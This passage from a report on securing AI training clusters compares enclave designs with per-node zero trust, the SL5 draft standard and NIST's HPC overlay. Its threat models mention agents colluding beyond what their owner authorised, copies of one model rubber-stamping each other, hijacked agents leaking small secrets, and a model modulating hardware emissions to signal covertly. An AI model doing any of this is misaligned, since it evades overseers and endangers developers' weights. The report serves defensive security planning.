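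The enclave design lets machines trust each other because they have the same owner and purpose, but agents with one owner might still cooperate in ways the owner had not authorised. Operators should therefore stop agents from exchanging traffic or sharing files unless a task requires it. The calculation for administrators does not apply to agents. Copies of one model may respond to a situation in the same way, so asking a second copy to approve the first one's actions could add little protection.

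The table compares an enclave that has guards and an egress cap with a cluster that verifies every node but has neither.

| Attacker | Trust enclave | Per-node zero trust | Do both fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator | Slows theft over the network, but a drive may get out | Limits each role, if the operator divides authority | Not if two people must approve each sensitive action |
| Several administrators working together | Slows theft over the network only | Fails if their roles add up to full access | Yes |
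| Engineer who remembers a method | No protection | No protection | Yes |
| Tampered switch | Switch reads and alters traffic | Encryption hides the traffic, but the switch can stall the run | No, for theft |
| Tampered network card | Card reads the node's traffic | Card holds the keys, but reaches only that node's data and peers | Partly |
| Someone with an interposer | Guards may keep them out | Attacker can forge attestation | Yes, if they can open a listed server |
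| Saboteur on an approved node | No protection | No protection against false results | Yes, unless the operator repeats some calculations |
| Poisoned training data | Screening catches some of it | No protection | Yes, against skilled attackers |
| Hijacked AI agent | Cap stops bulk theft, but not small secrets | Agent passes identity checks, but reaches only permitted files | Yes, for small secrets |

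## What do published designs and standards choose?

Most published designs check something inside the boundary, but they disagree about how much. The strictest, the SL5 draft standard, puts two boundaries around a model's weights and still requires the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. NIST's overlay for supercomputers starts from a lower level of security, and its 2025 draft accepts unencrypted traffic between compute nodes for performance. Isambard-AI checks users and administrators closely but does little between the nodes. Shared machines need internal separation to keep their users apart, a reason that doesn't apply to a developer with its own cluster. The SL5 draft requires internal checks because it expects some attackers to get inside.

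### Two boundaries around the weights

Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop an OC5 operation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, covering only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A control may therefore be missing from the draft because a developer could add it quickly, not because the group rejected it. The group also plans working prototypes, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive is a co-author of the draft.

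Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not mean they endorse all of it. Their contributions are also not evidence of how either company builds its own clusters.

The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in one facility and has no network link to any other enclave. Its hardware limits the rate at which it can send data to the rest of the SL5 Network. An engineer in an office on the SL5 Network can send approved code into an enclave and query the model there without direct access to the weights.

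A thief would have to get past both boundaries. After getting the example model's 2 TB through the enclave's egress cap, the thief would still have to get it off an air-gapped network, for example by carrying out a drive.

An air-gapped network can't serve customers over the internet, which would make it useless to many developers. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access. A company that still depends on selling access would have to run the copies that serve customers outside the air-gapped network, where they would be easier to attack.

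The draft requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. This is partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to communicate in secret. Shielding only the building would not stop such a signal from reaching a receiver inside it.

### What the SL5 draft checks inside an enclave

After building two boundaries, a developer might let the machines inside trust each other, but Thiergart and colleagues do not. Suppose a GPU in one node of the example cluster sends gradients to a GPU in another. Under their requirements, the transfer would go roughly like this:

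1. The GPUs check each other's factory-installed identity keys directly. Each can also prove that it started with authorised firmware.
2. The sender encrypts the gradients before putting them anywhere that its node's processor can read.
3. The receiver shuts its own node's processor out of the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the gradients.
4. The receiver computes with them, running only signed code. This covers the small compiled routines that make up the training program as well as the firmware.
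5. The receiver encrypts its results before giving the processor access to that memory again.

The SL5 draft also requires GPUs in the same node to encrypt the links between them, such as NVLink, and it treats the node's own processor as a possible attacker. The largest thing it trusts is therefore a single accelerator, of which the example cluster has 8,192. The strictest design in the table at the start authenticates and encrypts traffic between each pair of nodes, but it doesn't check traffic inside a node.

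Thiergart and colleagues want these features to protect the model when an intruder controls the host, listens on the cables or attacks the hardware itself. The egress cap limits theft in all these cases, but it doesn't help with the draft's other two objectives, keeping models uncorrupted and available. Signed code and authenticated links make corruption harder.

The draft does not limit which accelerators in an enclave may contact each other, or which parts of a checkpoint each may read. A GPU can confirm that its peer is genuine and runs approved firmware, but this check doesn't establish whether the two should communicate. The lack of a limit on checkpoint access is a real gap, because that limit reduces the damage from a compromise more than any other internal control. The omission is probably a matter of timing, because an operator can add such a limit in software without years of notice.

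The draft also gives no estimate of how much its internal checks would slow training. The closest hardware with published tests is NVIDIA's Blackwell. Its TEEs made full training steps 11 to 27 per cent longer on single servers. Chips that control their own memory isolation might slow training by more or less than this.

A developer could build most of the boundary with existing equipment, but no current commercial chip has all the features the draft calls for inside it. If suitable chips don't arrive by 2028 or 2029, a developer who followed the rest of the draft would have a strong boundary around machines that trust each other more than Thiergart and colleagues intended. They describe the egress cap as the control that still holds when the others fail, so their design would lose much of its protection against sabotage but keep most of its protection against bulk theft.

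There are two proposed ways to stop an intruder from combining approved operations into a leak. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, which requires the manufacturer's help. In the second, the developer fuses many operations into a few large programs and checks those, so a compromised host has fewer pieces to rearrange. This needs no help from the manufacturer but may make the training software harder to write.

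### Code written by AI models

Signing suits code that people write and review at their own pace, but a model doing research could write experiments much faster than people can review them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let such code run without full human review, but only outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. The model that designs the experiments stays inside an enclave because its weights are there.

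The protected model could save bandwidth at the boundary by sending out only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside would turn into code. A 10,000-word plan is about 60 kilobytes and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in half a second. The operator could also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for every 500 tokens of answer, removing the reasoning cuts the outgoing text by 95 per cent.

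Because a bandwidth cap does not stop small secrets, Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring of outgoing data for hidden messages.

This arrangement works best for experiments on smaller models, which can stay outside the enclaves. Fine-tuning the protected model or studying its inner workings needs direct access to its weights, so code for that work must pass testing and signing even if a model wrote it. A company that had automated its research would wait longest for experiments on its most valuable model. The draft standard is written mainly for such companies, but it does not explain how to shorten the wait.

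### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence that could change their requirements, and they single out three uncertainties that could change the whole architecture. Two are their doubts, mentioned earlier, about private staff vetting and detecting poisoned data. The third is whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states.

The last question matters most to the choice between the two designs. The draft already allows encrypted links between sites on the SL5 Network, but not between enclaves, so the links can carry code and experiments but not weights. If the links proved safe enough, a developer could join enclaves at several sites and train across them, extending the trusted area from one building to several.

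An appendix lists further questions, some of which concern the draft's main protections. The draft does not settle how low the egress cap should be, but says it should depend on the size of the model and the attackers being defended against. Other open questions are whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time, whether checking the order of operations is feasible for training, and whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building.

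The draft bases its building rules on those for facilities where US agencies handle sensitive intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask how much assurance this gives compared with government approval. A company under pressure to start a training run would be judging its own building, so outsiders would have reason to trust the certificate less.

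### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

NIST groups the security controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue into baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. On 4 May 2026, NIST announced the final version of SP 800-234, an overlay that adapts 60 controls for supercomputers, including those that train AI models (NIST, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) built it on the moderate baseline and describe high performance as a fundamental requirement.

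*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the public draft of a year earlier, used the same baseline and also adapted 60 controls. Its 288 controls are the 287 in the moderate baseline and one that limits how many sessions a person can have open at once. The other 228 are unchanged from the catalogue. The SL5 standard is also an overlay on SP 800-53, but the plan is to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, a much stricter US defence framework.

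In the 2025 draft, a user can reach a compute node only if the scheduler has assigned it to that user's job. Connections between a job's processes on different nodes count as authorised. The last check on compute nodes is therefore made per job, and it depends on the scheduler. An intruder who can forge the scheduler's credentials, for example with a copy of Slurm's shared MUNGE key, can defeat the check.

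People must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a hardware token, to enter the system. They can then move between nodes without a second factor unless they switch to a different identity. Requiring a second factor at login would probably have stopped the 2020 attackers, who logged in to supercomputers with stolen SSH credentials, from entering each new centre. It would do little against an intruder who had already taken over an authenticated session.

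The draft advises caution about requiring users to log in again during a job. A node may look idle while it waits for another node to finish, and logging the user out can hang the job. Many operators therefore set the re-login interval to infinity. The draft keeps normal repeat logins for the management servers, which only administrators use, and recommends reaching those servers through a gateway on a path that ordinary users don't share.

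The draft's rules for storage are looser. Users reach files through a file system mounted on the nodes, and the draft states that they should need no further authorisation after entering the system. In a cluster training one model, a compromised node could then reach every checkpoint unless the operator added its own limits.

Guo and colleagues write that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time", though they expect it to become feasible as hardware and software improve. They suggest private networks that outside machines cannot address, but these do not protect nodes from a compromised neighbour. The draft gives no measurements to support its view of encryption, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of well under 1 per cent for network cards that encrypt at full speed. The view is fair for the many existing machines that lack such cards. GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*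 reports more hopeful remarks by Yang Guo, who said that efficient encryption and dividing a system into zones can improve its security without affecting performance.

The draft's monitoring recommendations also take performance into account. It recommends that operators log the management servers in the most detail, then the login servers, with storage and compute nodes a lower priority. If a firewall would slow a large transfer, operators can inspect a copy of the traffic and let the original through, so they may discover an attack only after it has entered. Where nodes are identical, the draft allows operators to scan just one for known flaws. This can find flaws that all the nodes share, but it would miss an intruder who had changed one of the others.

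The draft's advice on backups assumes a machine very different from a frontier training cluster. Guo and colleagues write that intermediate results often change and have "little innate value", so operators may decide not to back them up. That is reasonable for a weather simulation, which researchers can run again from the same inputs. But a training run's intermediate results are checkpoints, and a late checkpoint is worth almost as much as the finished model.

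### The same controls, filled in differently

Both standards adapt SP 800-53, so they can be compared control by control. The table compares the SL5 draft's rules for a Weight Enclave with the rules for compute nodes in the 2025 draft of SP 800-234.

| Control in SP 800-53 | Thiergart and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IA-3, authenticating devices | Every accelerator, using keys in its hardware | Unchanged from the catalogue, so the operator chooses which devices |
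| SC-8(1), encrypting traffic | All links between accelerators | Possibly infeasible inside the system, so private networks can replace it |
| CM-7(5), running only approved software | All code, with no interactive coding | Possibly impractical where users bring their own programs |
| SI-7, checking software integrity | All code on the accelerators | System software and firmware, not users' programs |
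| AC-4, controlling flows of data | Outside data waits until it passes screening | Operators may inspect a copy while the original goes through |

The first row shows how much a standard can leave to the operator. NIST's catalogue acknowledges that device authentication is hard at scale and lets organisations limit it to certain types of device. An operator could satisfy SP 800-234 by authenticating only the management servers, while the SL5 draft names the accelerators. Two operators could therefore both claim to meet IA-3 even if only one of them checked its compute nodes.

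The software rows differ mainly because of who uses the machines. A research supercomputer runs programs its operators have never seen, so a list of approved software would need constant updating. A cluster that trains one model runs a few programs for weeks, so an operator can realistically approve each one.

### Shared and single-owner clusters

Suppose 16 customers each rent 64 of the example cluster's 1,024 nodes. On an open fabric, an intruder on one node can contact 1,023 others, 960 of which belong to other customers. Giving each customer a separate partition cuts the number to 63, all rented by the same customer. If a single run fills the cluster, partitioning by customer leaves the number at 1,023.

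The rules are also easier to write for a shared cluster. Nodes of different customers never need to communicate, so an operator can block traffic between them without knowing what the customers are running. To divide a single run, the operator has to know how the training program splits the model and change the rules whenever the developer changes the split.

National supercomputers such as Isambard-AI serve researchers from many institutions, whom their operators have admitted and can usually identify. Isambard-AI's zero trust architecture, as its builders described it in 2024, covers access to the machine more than traffic between its nodes. That is a sensible priority, because the most likely intruder is someone using a researcher's stolen password.

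Commercial clouds are harder to secure because a customer may be hostile and have root access to the nodes. The 2025 draft of SP 800-234 notes that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, but it does require operators to clear a GPU's memory before giving the GPU to the next user. That requirement matters little on a cluster where the next user is the same company. For rented machines, NVIDIA offers the separate partition for each tenant and the ready-made security profile described earlier.

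Tenancy alone does not explain how these documents differ on internal checks. The SL5 draft is for a developer with its own cluster, yet it has the most internal checks because Thiergart and colleagues plan for insiders, tampered parts and compromised hosts, all of which can already be inside a cluster with one owner. Anthropic, which set its ASL-3 protections against weaker attackers, separates its networks by sensitivity but has not described any checks between the nodes of one training job.

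A developer that rents a whole cluster falls between these cases. It shares the cluster with no other tenants, but the provider's staff run the management plane and could read the memory of its nodes. The SL5 draft requires an accelerator to block access by its own host, which would help such a developer even more than one that owns its machines. The draft's staffing rules would be harder to meet, because anyone who enters the protected rooms unescorted needs the highest clearance, and a provider's technicians would rarely have it.

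The draft also brings a kind of tenancy into clusters with a single owner. Thiergart and colleagues confine experiments that AI models run, treating the models' code much as a cloud provider treats a customer's. An operator could do the same for separate teams of agents, giving each team its own partition and storage permissions, even though every agent works for the same company.
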